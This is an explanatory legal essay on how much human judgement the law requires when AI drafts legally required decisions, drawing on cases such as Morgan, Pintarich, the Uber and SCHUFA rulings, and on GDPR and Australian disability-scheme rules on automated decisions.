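# Human judgement and legal responsibility when AI performs legally required tasks

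## What does it mean for the law to require a person's judgement?

Many laws require a particular person to decide, check, certify or supervise something. For example, an official rules on a claim for benefits, a lawyer signs a court filing, a doctor judges whether a treatment is necessary, and a commander approves an attack. A *legally required task* is one that a law, a professional rule or a binding contract obliges someone to perform. The *responsible person* is the human whom the law names, or will hold to account, for that task. AI systems can now do much of the reading, weighing and drafting that such tasks involve, while the responsible person's name stays on the result. How much of the thinking that person must still do depends on why the law assigned the task to a person.

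### Why the law names a person

A legislature that cared only about correct results could set a maximum error rate and allow any method that met it. That would be enough for some decisions. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, an essay on AI in public administration, Pasquale (2025) accepts automation for issuing online fishing licences and for ticketing drivers shown on video running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human reasonably soon and nearby. He thinks decisions that simple are relatively rare.

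Many legally required tasks have no agreed answer to check the work against. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, lists the situations in which computation cannot take over the final acceptance of work: nobody can state the requirement formally, experts legitimately disagree, or regulation requires a named person. Experts can disagree, for example, about whether someone's pain is bad enough to keep them from working. When there is no agreed outcome to measure, the legal test has to be who made the decision and how.

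Someone also has to be able to answer for the decision afterwards. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's idea that accountability is a relationship, defined by who owes an account, to whom, for which conduct and with what consequences. On this view, giving a system a cognitive task does not by itself discharge the duties of the human role. States have taken the same position on weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapon systems, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

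Pasquale also argues that whoever makes a legal decision should be able to understand how a refusal will affect the person refused, and that a language model only simulates this understanding. This argument is easier to dispute than the argument from accountability, which does not depend on his account of language models.

None of these reasons implies that a person is more accurate than a machine. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* guarantees human authority but says explicitly that it does not guarantee human correctness. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) takes a responsible human signatory as a fixed requirement and treats whether human checkpoints improve the result as a question for experiments. People often confuse the claim that a person must answer for a decision with the claim that a person will catch its errors. Evidence that people catch few errors would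 greatly weaken the case for human checking but have little effect on the case for human answerability.

### A benefits officer with forty claims a day

In a hypothetical case, a statute requires an officer in a benefits agency to decide whether each claimant qualifies for a disability payment. The officer must decide 40 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves at most twelve minutes for each. An AI system has already gone through every file (medical reports, the claimant's statement, letters from employers) and drafted a decision with reasons, which the officer can sign or change. One claimant, who has a spinal condition, wrote that she can walk 200 metres on a good day, perhaps once a week. The draft includes only the words "can walk 200 metres" from her statement, and it recommends refusal.

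The officer might work by *unread approval*: open the draft, sign it, open the next. The wrong refusal goes out within seconds.

Or the officer might do a *plausibility check*, reading the draft to see whether the reasons support the result. The officer would then notice if the draft contradicted itself or applied the rules of a different benefit, but would miss the mistake about the walking distance, because the draft is coherent and the missing words are in a document the officer never opened.

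An officer working *file first* reads the file, notes a provisional view and only then opens the draft, so the discrepancy is easy to see. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* proposes much the same order for accountants, who would record an independent estimate, then see the AI output with links to its sources, verify its evidence and reasoning, and document their own conclusion. But an officer with a thick file cannot do this in twelve minutes, let alone 40 times a day.

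The example is close to practice. Pasquale discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The department aims to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree, but five minutes is hardly enough time to read the transcript as well as the ruling.

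### Using a tool, relying on advice, handing over the decision

A person *uses a tool* when they choose the question and the criterion and a device carries out a step, as when the officer has software add up a claimant's earnings. A person *relies on advice* when someone or something else offers a view on the merits and the person weighs it. A person *hands over the decision* when that view becomes the decision without the person weighing it.

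The same software can be used for all of these. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on AI in scholarship, distinguishes between them by how the output is used. A scholar who has a model survey the literature may be delegating a routine chore, but the delegation becomes cognitive once the scholar bases substantive selection and judgement on the output. Similarly, the officer delegates a chore by asking the system to put the medical reports in date order, but asking it which reports deserve weight involves the central question in the claim.

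Taking advice is harder to distinguish from handing over the decision, since in both cases the officer ends up agreeing with somebody else. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) offers a workable test, taken from academic peer review. A person owns a judgement if they understand it, endorse it and will answer for its consequences. A reviewer who forms a view of a paper and has AI polish the wording still owns the judgement, but one who submits AI-written objections that they could not evaluate or defend does not. A reviewer may also adopt an AI's criticism and own the judgement, provided they assess the criticism independently first.

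Courts made similar distinctions well before language models. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case on Aboriginal heritage that Pasquale discusses, a minister had relied on a summary of representations that the statute told him to consider. The judges held that a minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but could not rely on other people's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel held that a summary alone could not be enough. American law seems less strict. A post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment quotes a warning from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that an agency may breach its duty to consider public comments if it depends on "severely skewed staff summaries". This suggests that a fair summary would often be acceptable. An officer who makes only a plausibility check has read a summary, and in the walking case that summary was skewed.

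A person can hand over a judgement openly or while still signing off on the result. The legal scholar Adam Samaha's article *Rubber Stamps* (2025) distinguishes actual power, which means doing the work and deciding, from formal authority, which means signing off. Someone who exercises independent judgement holds both, as Daniel Walters explains in a review for the law journal Jotwell. Open delegation transfers both to another actor, while a rubber stamp transfers only the power. *Rubber-stamping* therefore means approving an output without considering whether it is right. Approving it unread is the pure case, and checking only whether it is plausible falls somewhere between that and independent judgement.

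Calling the AI a tool does not show which of these acts took place. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes a US case about the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration office. The office had ChatGPT classify research and cultural grants by whether they related to diversity, then used the classifications to justify ending grants. The court found that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes. This finding establishes who is responsible, but it does not show that anyone considered whether a given classification was right, and the article treats the episode as rubber-stamping.

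Samaha is fairly tolerant of rubber-stamping. In the abstract reprinted in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he calls the case against it in government "surprisingly limited". Overloaded officials may sensibly save their attention for the decisions that matter most, and current law largely permits this. He also warns that cheap machines for writing reasons make rubber-stamping easier to hide and harder to stop. Pasquale wants courts to require active consideration by a human mind. They disagree about whether a decision-maker's thinking matters only when it improves decisions without taking too much time or money, or also because the person affected is owed it.

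### Cognitive agency and cognitive engagement

*Cognitive agency* is a person's capacity to form their own judgement on a matter, and their use of that capacity. *Cognitive engagement* is the thinking a person actually does on a given case, including reading, weighing, doubting and concluding. An officer with twenty years' experience may have the capacity to judge a disability claim but spend only four seconds on it, with no real engagement. The reverse happens when a newcomer works carefully through a medical report without the knowledge to assess it.

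Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, contrasts this with "cognitive offloading", where someone delegates a discrete task but stays engaged in their own reasoning. An officer who lets software do the arithmetic is offloading, but letting it settle who is disabled is surrender, even if the officer feels busy.

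### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person's willingness to exercise judgement is not enough if their job does not give them the means to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to argue that a person who supervises an AI system needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reduce its risks, and that oversight is ineffective if any one of these is missing.

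*Causal power* is the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the human overseer's actions by default. An officer exercises causal power through an *override*, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The officer has only a pseudo-option if a supervisor routinely restores the AI's answer, but has a real, if unattractive, option if an override merely means extra paperwork. Nevada's plan seems to offer a real but unattractive option, since the referee can revise a draft but the department then investigates the discrepancy.

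*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything. The officer needs to know the eligibility rules, have some idea of where the system tends to fail, and have the file. An officer who reads only the draft cannot know what it leaves out. Sterz and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, whose list of oversight measures covers understanding a system's output but not its input.

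*Self-control* means that a person can choose a course of action and carry it through. People can lose it when they are exhausted, or when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An officer who has read thirty-four sound drafts that day may intend to read the thirty-fifth carefully but fail to do so. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

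*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. An officer whose manager counts only closed claims has a reason not to look for problems. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even a duty to explain oneself can backfire, if overseers let an output stand to avoid writing a report that justifies changing it.

On this account, the first three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible, and effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An alert officer who has time, access to the file and a working override, but signs without reading, is ineffective and fully to blame. An officer who has twelve minutes and only a nominal option to override is also ineffective, but much less morally responsible. This seems to match how people in that position feel. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less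 knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. The law may still hold the overloaded officer responsible, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for legal responsibility. They also regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough.

### How the law ties responsibility to a person

The law makes a person responsible in five main ways, which require different amounts of thought. An officer might sign a draft without reading it, and the draft might happen to be right.

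Under a *duty to decide personally*, a decision is valid only if the person given the power to make it reached their own conclusion. If they did not, a court can set the decision aside even if the result was correct. The law firm Torkin Manes reports a ruling that an adjudicator may use AI for research but may not delegate the drafting of the decision to it.

*Certification* is a signature or statement by which a person vouches for the content of a document. The signer needs grounds for what they vouch for, and may face professional sanctions or legal liability if it is false. The blog post *Just delete it* (2025) says that in both law and engineering, others may do the work but whoever signs is responsible for it. If the officer's form says "I have considered all the evidence", an officer who signs without doing so makes a false statement, even if the approval happens to be correct.

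Negligence law works differently, because it generally requires harm. The *standard of care* is the conduct expected of a reasonable person in the same role, and someone who falls below it pays for the foreseeable damage they cause. A correct decision causes no such damage, so nobody has a claim. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is the fullest recent account of how English law applies to AI. It is a non-binding legal statement drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, and published in July 2026. According to Whittaker's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, fail to validate its output, or fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

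*Human oversight* is a duty to monitor an AI system and to intervene or stop it when needed. It requires sustained attention across many cases. An officer who approves a draft without reading it falls short of this duty even if the draft is correct, because an officer who doesn't read the drafts will not notice when they start to go wrong. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The Act sets significant penalties for breaches of its duties, aimed mainly at the organisations that build or deploy the system. Data protection law has a related threshold, *meaningful human involvement*, which is the degree of human participation needed for a decision not to count in law as solely automated. An agency whose officers approve drafts without reading them risks falling below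 that threshold.

The *liability of an employer for its staff* requires no thought from the employer. If an employee commits a legal wrong at work, the employer is liable even if it was not at fault. An AI system is not a legal person, so the employer is not liable in this way for the system's own failures, only for those of the people who misuse it. Some other duties can make an organisation liable for the system's failures too. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital, which cannot delegate its duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing its use. The Taskforce's statement does not cover public authorities' use of AI, so it would apply to a private insurer that set its staff a quota of forty claims a day, but not to the officer's agency.

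## When is a decision legally the person's own?

When the law requires someone to decide personally, the validity of the decision depends on who reached it. Long before AI, courts had to work out what counts as reaching a decision, often in cases about busy officials who signed what their staff had prepared. More recently, an Australian court considered a letter that a computer composed and nobody at the agency read.

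### "The one who decides must hear"

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute allowed such an order only after a "full hearing". An examiner had taken the testimony, and an acting secretary had listened to the oral argument. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or considered their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to his staff in private.

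The lower court struck out these allegations. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court restored them, holding that the order was void if the agencies had not had a full hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". By this he meant that the decision-maker must consider the evidence and argument, but need not be present when they are given. An examiner may take testimony, "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse it, and the parties may argue in writing. But the officer who makes the findings "must consider and appraise the evidence which justifies them".

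The Secretary alone took responsibility for the order, but only the Assistant Secretary had heard the argument. That split was the problem, rather than delegation itself. If the Assistant Secretary had also made the order, the only issue would have been whether the Secretary could lawfully delegate the job to him.

Hughes also addressed the objection that an officer's failure to consider the evidence doesn't matter if the evidence supports the findings. Courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive because they assumed that the officer had worked through the evidence and conscientiously reached a conclusion. If the officer has not done so, courts have no reason to defer. This argument applies fairly well to AI because it does not depend on the officer being more accurate than the staff or a machine.

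The ruling has limits because it interpreted a statute that required a hearing, a duty Hughes distinguished from ordinary executive action. He also left open how much of the record an officer must read, saying only that the duty must be performed "in a substantial manner". The Court sent the case back for the lower court to establish the facts, and in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) it held the order void for lack of a full hearing. In 1941, in the same dispute, it discouraged parties from questioning officials about their reasoning, which left the duty in place but made breaches hard to prove.

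An AI system that puts a claimant's medical reports in order and summarises them does roughly the work that Hughes allowed subordinates to do. A benefits officer who signs the system's draft refusal without looking at any evidence does what the agencies alleged the Secretary did.

### Officials who act in a minister's name

British courts were less strict about who in a department does the work. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company whose factory the government had requisitioned during the war complained that the minister had never considered the matter personally. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, answered that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally. Responsible officials exercise the minister's powers, and the law treats their decisions as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for those decisions and for choosing an unsuitable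 official to make them.

The *Carltona* doctrine does not apply when Parliament requires a minister to act personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had considered his detention order although the legislation required the Secretary of State to do so personally.

*Carltona* is looser than *Morgan* in one respect, because the person whose name is on the decision may know nothing about it. But an official with authority still considers the matter and reaches a conclusion. Treating a program as one of these officials would be a considerable stretch, because Lord Greene's reasoning relies on a chain of people who can answer to one another. Australian legislative drafters do not rely on extending *Carltona* in this way. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor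 Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in the legislation.

### A letter without a decision

Without such authority, a court may find that an agency's computer has produced something that looks like a decision but is not one. This happened to Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer who had filed four years of returns late. In November 2014 the tax office calculated that he owed about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The officer who received the request, Ian Celantano, had authority to grant it but wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than $75,000.

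Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Celantano noted that he wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano promising that if he paid by February it would be "all over and done with", and remembered asking for this in writing so he could take it to the bank.

On 8 December Celantano keyed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter that he had not read. In the letter the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him money, and he paid on the due date. The office continued to consider the interest, refused to waive most of it, and told him that it had issued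 the letter in error. In 2016 it agreed to a partial waiver, partly because the letter had been misleading.

Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed with him about what the letter meant: on its natural reading, the payment settled the whole account. He still lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest has two elements:

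- a mental process of reaching a conclusion
- an outward expression of that conclusion.

The letter met the second requirement, but nobody had met the first. Although Celantano had concluded that Pintarich should have time to pay, he had reached no conclusion about waiving the interest, and no other authorised officer was considering it.

The majority in *Pintarich* took this test from a refugee case, *Semunigus*, in which a tribunal member had signed a decision and then received further submissions. Everyone accepted that the member had made up his mind, and the dispute was about whether he could still change it. The court therefore did not have to consider an outward act with no thought behind it. The *Pintarich* majority called the test a general statement and accepted that it might not suit every issue.

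They also conceded that the result might seem unfair and that people might be less able to rely on official letters, but they thought the situation unlikely to arise often. Pintarich tried to add arguments from contract and estoppel (a rule that can stop someone going back on a representation that another person relied on), but he raised them too late for the tax office to respond with evidence. The case therefore does not show that a person in his position has no remedy. Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal, as Huggins (2018) reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*.

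### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but suspected that this description was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions and involved people only when somebody sought a review. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his ordinary job, had the authority to waive the interest, and intended to send a letter.

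Kerr compared the case to that of an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. The majority's rule seems to cover that officer too, which would let an agency disown a typist's error as well as a computer's. Kerr thought that letting officials renounce their own letters because of what they had privately been thinking would "turn on its head" basic administrative law. He also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter and was not a party to the case.

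The underlying disagreement is about whether thought affects a decision's existence or only its validity. For the majority, there is no decision without thought, so the agency can carry on as if nothing had happened. For Kerr, a decision made without thought may well be invalid, but it has practical effect until someone gets it set aside. (The tax office chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, so Kerr could not rule in its favour on that basis.) His approach seems better because it makes an agency give a legal reason for escaping its mistake. The drawback is that his test for whether a decision exists, taken alone, requires hardly any thought from anyone, so any further requirement must come from the rules on validity.

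The evidence also fits Kerr's prediction better than the majority's. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions that let computers make decisions for Australian federal agencies. After the case, a senator asked the tax office how taxpayers could rely on its letters, and a senior official promised steps to make automated correspondence reliable.

### The benefits officer under both tests

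Suppose the benefits officer signs the AI's draft refusal unread, and the claimant with the spinal condition wrongly loses her payment. If the officer saw the word "refuse" and meant to refuse, a court applying the majority's test could find that the officer reached a conclusion, though only just. If the officer did not notice even the result, it is doubtful that the officer went through any mental process of reaching it. The trial judge in *Pintarich* had described the requirement more strictly, as deliberation, assessment or analysis.

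A finding that no decision exists may not help her much. Her claim would still be open, but she would first have to prove what the officer did or did not think, and the agency might object that she has no decision to appeal. In Kerr's view, she has a refusal and can challenge it on the ground that the officer never considered her statement. People suing the American insurer Cigna make a similar complaint about doctors who signed denials in batches.

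Now suppose the draft wrongly grants her the payment, and she signs a lease on a flat she can afford only with the money. Under the majority's test, the agency could call the officer to testify that they had never considered the claim, and then withdraw the grant. The agency would also hold most of the evidence about whether the officer had considered it. Kerr's test prevents the agency from relying on its own rubber-stamping to escape the consequences of its mistake.

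The two approaches differ less when the officer does a plausibility check, because the officer has then reached a conclusion and a decision exists under either test. The remaining question is whether the officer considered what the law required. *Morgan* and *Tickner v Chapman*, the Australian case on ministers and summaries, both suggest that the officer must consider the evidence itself.

### Statutes that supply the decision-maker

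A legislature can avoid the problem by enacting that a computer's output counts as a decision. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example of a law that treats a program's decisions as those of a government agency. Under such a law, a decision can exist without anyone having reached a conclusion, so an agency would find it much harder to disown the output by arguing that nobody had reached one.

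Such laws usually also name someone to answer for the output. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies that they must nominate a person by position or title, typically the minister or agency head, who is "taken" to have made the decision. The agency itself can be the nominee if it is a separate legal entity. A nominated person may never have seen the case. Hughes was troubled by this separation of hearing from responsibility, but here the legislature has chosen it.

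This arrangement is sensible for checking whether an applicant is old enough. It is harder to justify for deciding whether someone is a "fit and proper person", which requires evaluative judgement. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they automate decisions that may involve such judgement or discretion.

In 2026 Australia went further, in a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for more than 770,000 people. The Bill, as the government introduced it in May, allowed the head of the scheme's agency to have computer programs take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. A program could therefore supply even the mental process that was missing in *Pintarich*. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability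 Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, knew of no precedent for this in Australian law, although they counted 46 earlier provisions that let computers make decisions.

The powers were broad, covering the payment or rejection of claims and the approval of certain support plans, and the minister could add further kinds of decision later by legislative instrument (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). In July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026*, 2026). The department's summary of the Senate's changes, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment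 (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation. The Bill became law in August as the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026). People with Disability Australia says automated action starts seven days after signature (*What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next*).

Brennan and colleagues objected to the Bill partly because they think automated systems, however sophisticated, can rarely assess an individual's circumstances with enough nuance. That objection may weaken as systems improve, but their objections about correcting decisions would not. Under the Bill, only the head of the agency could replace a computer's decision with a better one. The head could not delegate this power to staff and had no duty to consider a request to use it. The government's explanatory memorandum described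 human oversight of the final decision as a check on computers, but the Bill did not require it. Brennan and colleagues proposed a general bar on automating discretion, with an exception where automation clearly benefits the person affected. That exception makes sense because a wrongly refused claimant suffers more from a lack of human attention than one whose claim is correctly granted in seconds.

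A law can also require a human to take part in a decision without letting them exercise judgement. In Australian aged care, human assessors collect information about an older person, and a mandatory tool then classifies how much support the person can get. Assessors have been unable to override the tool, even when someone whose health had worsened received a lower classification. iTnews reports in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* that the health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it as of July 2026. Brennan and colleagues describe a similar plan for disability assessments, in which staff could ask for a new assessment with different inputs but could not change the funding that the tool generated. An agency spokesperson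 said that this was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Under either test in *Pintarich*, carrying out the assessments is not enough, because the assessors would reach no conclusion about funding.

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023, a royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts, recommended that the government consider one. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), and in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). By September an independent MP had introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people when automation had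 determined an outcome and would allow humans to override it (*Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*, 2026). People often cannot find out that automation was involved. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, iTnews reports.

### Judges

Hughes called the Secretary's duty "akin to that of a judge" to convey how personal it was. The duty is strictest for judges, who cannot have a clerk decide a case in their name, whereas a minister can act through officials under *Carltona*. The parties present their evidence and arguments to a particular judge or panel, who must be independent even of other judges. The loser has to accept the result because that judge or panel considered what the parties presented. Clerks do research and write drafts, much as Hughes allowed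 subordinates to sift evidence, but the judge must reach the conclusion.

Official guidance on AI broadly follows this division. In interim guidance of July 2025, the US federal judiciary cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and advised them to verify anything that AI produces. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) similarly allow AI to assist judges but not to replace their judgement. The judiciary of England and Wales, in guidance updated in October 2025, holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It accepts that AI may be useful for summarising text but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. By contrast, the ruling that Torkin Manes reports let an adjudicator use AI for research but not for drafting, so there is no settled list of permitted tasks yet.

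A British tax judge, Christopher McNall, showed how a judge can divide work with AI in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a document disclosure dispute that he decided without a hearing. He said that he had used AI to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research, and he said that he alone had weighed the arguments.

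Two American federal judges issued rulings containing errors that summer after their staff had used AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misstated case outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes, because it named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual review.

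Wingate's explanation is close to Celantano's. An early draft went onto the public docket before anyone had checked it properly, and its text was not what he would have wanted. But he did not treat the order as if it had never existed. Kerr had used court orders to make this point in *Pintarich*: an order is a decision even when it does not match what the judge intended, and the court must correct or recall it.

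## How much human involvement do data protection and AI laws demand?

When nobody has thought about an official's decision, a court may hold that the decision is invalid or never existed. Data protection law instead restricts the important decisions that computers make about people, and the restrictions no longer apply once a human takes a real part in the decision. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how large that part must be. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of certain systems even if a person takes the final decision.

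### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing.

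An organisation may automate such decisions only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. EU regulators read the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

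All of this applies only if the decision was *solely* automated, so a bank whose staff decide on loan refusals does not need one of the three justifications. A single click by an employee is not enough to escape the rules, under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), quotes the main passages. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

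An agency whose benefits officers sign AI drafts unread would therefore be making solely automated decisions, and would need a law that authorises them.

### What Uber could not show

Four Uber drivers tested the guidelines in the Dutch courts after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged them using dozens of rules. Uber said that a specialised team had then investigated each case under protocols that required staff to look at facts beyond the software's output. Two employees had to agree before an account could be closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of this process as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

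On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It did not find that the reviewers had done nothing. It found that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* and WageIndicator's *April 2023* describe what was missing:

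- an explanation of how the reviewers had influenced the decisions
- any sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or heard their side
- examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver and then decided whether to close the account.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. The court thought the interview made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

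An interview is an imperfect sign that a reviewer thought about a case, since an interviewer can ask questions without considering the answers, and a reviewer can think hard about a file without phoning anyone. But an interview may bring in information that the software never had, and it leaves evidence that it took place. Uber's protocols were weaker evidence, since a rule that staff must look at other facts does not show that they did. A benefits agency would have the same problem if it could produce only a manual telling officers to read the file. Figures on how often officers changed a draft, and why, would be stronger evidence.

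In a later case against Uber, which involved no human reviewers, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and had blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, which had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026).

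The fine suggests that a temporary block can be a decision in its own right. If so, a careful review before the permanent closure comes too late for the block, because the driver has already lost income. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company has appealed, and the outcome is uncertain. As of October, no court had given a final ruling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis in which close to 40% of all announced GDPR fines, by value, had failed in court or were under challenge.

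### When a score is the decision

In the Uber cases, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers. But often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it, so each can say the other is responsible. In one such case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method only in general terms and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

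The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every loan application. The EU Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as making a decision. The agency would not have to give the woman an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank would not know enough to give one.

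After SCHUFA, an organisation cannot rely on a human having given the final answer, because what matters is how far the earlier output determined that answer. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying it to an AI draft that passes to an officer within one agency would extend it. The reasoning still fits well, because if officers sign nearly every draft, the draft starts to look like the decision.

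However, a high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because officers who carefully check a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time. The Court did not define "strongly" or say how to distinguish justified agreement from deference.

### The tests that regulators use

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on *profiling*, which means using a person's data to evaluate or predict things about them.

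The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained the test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The human involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
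- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
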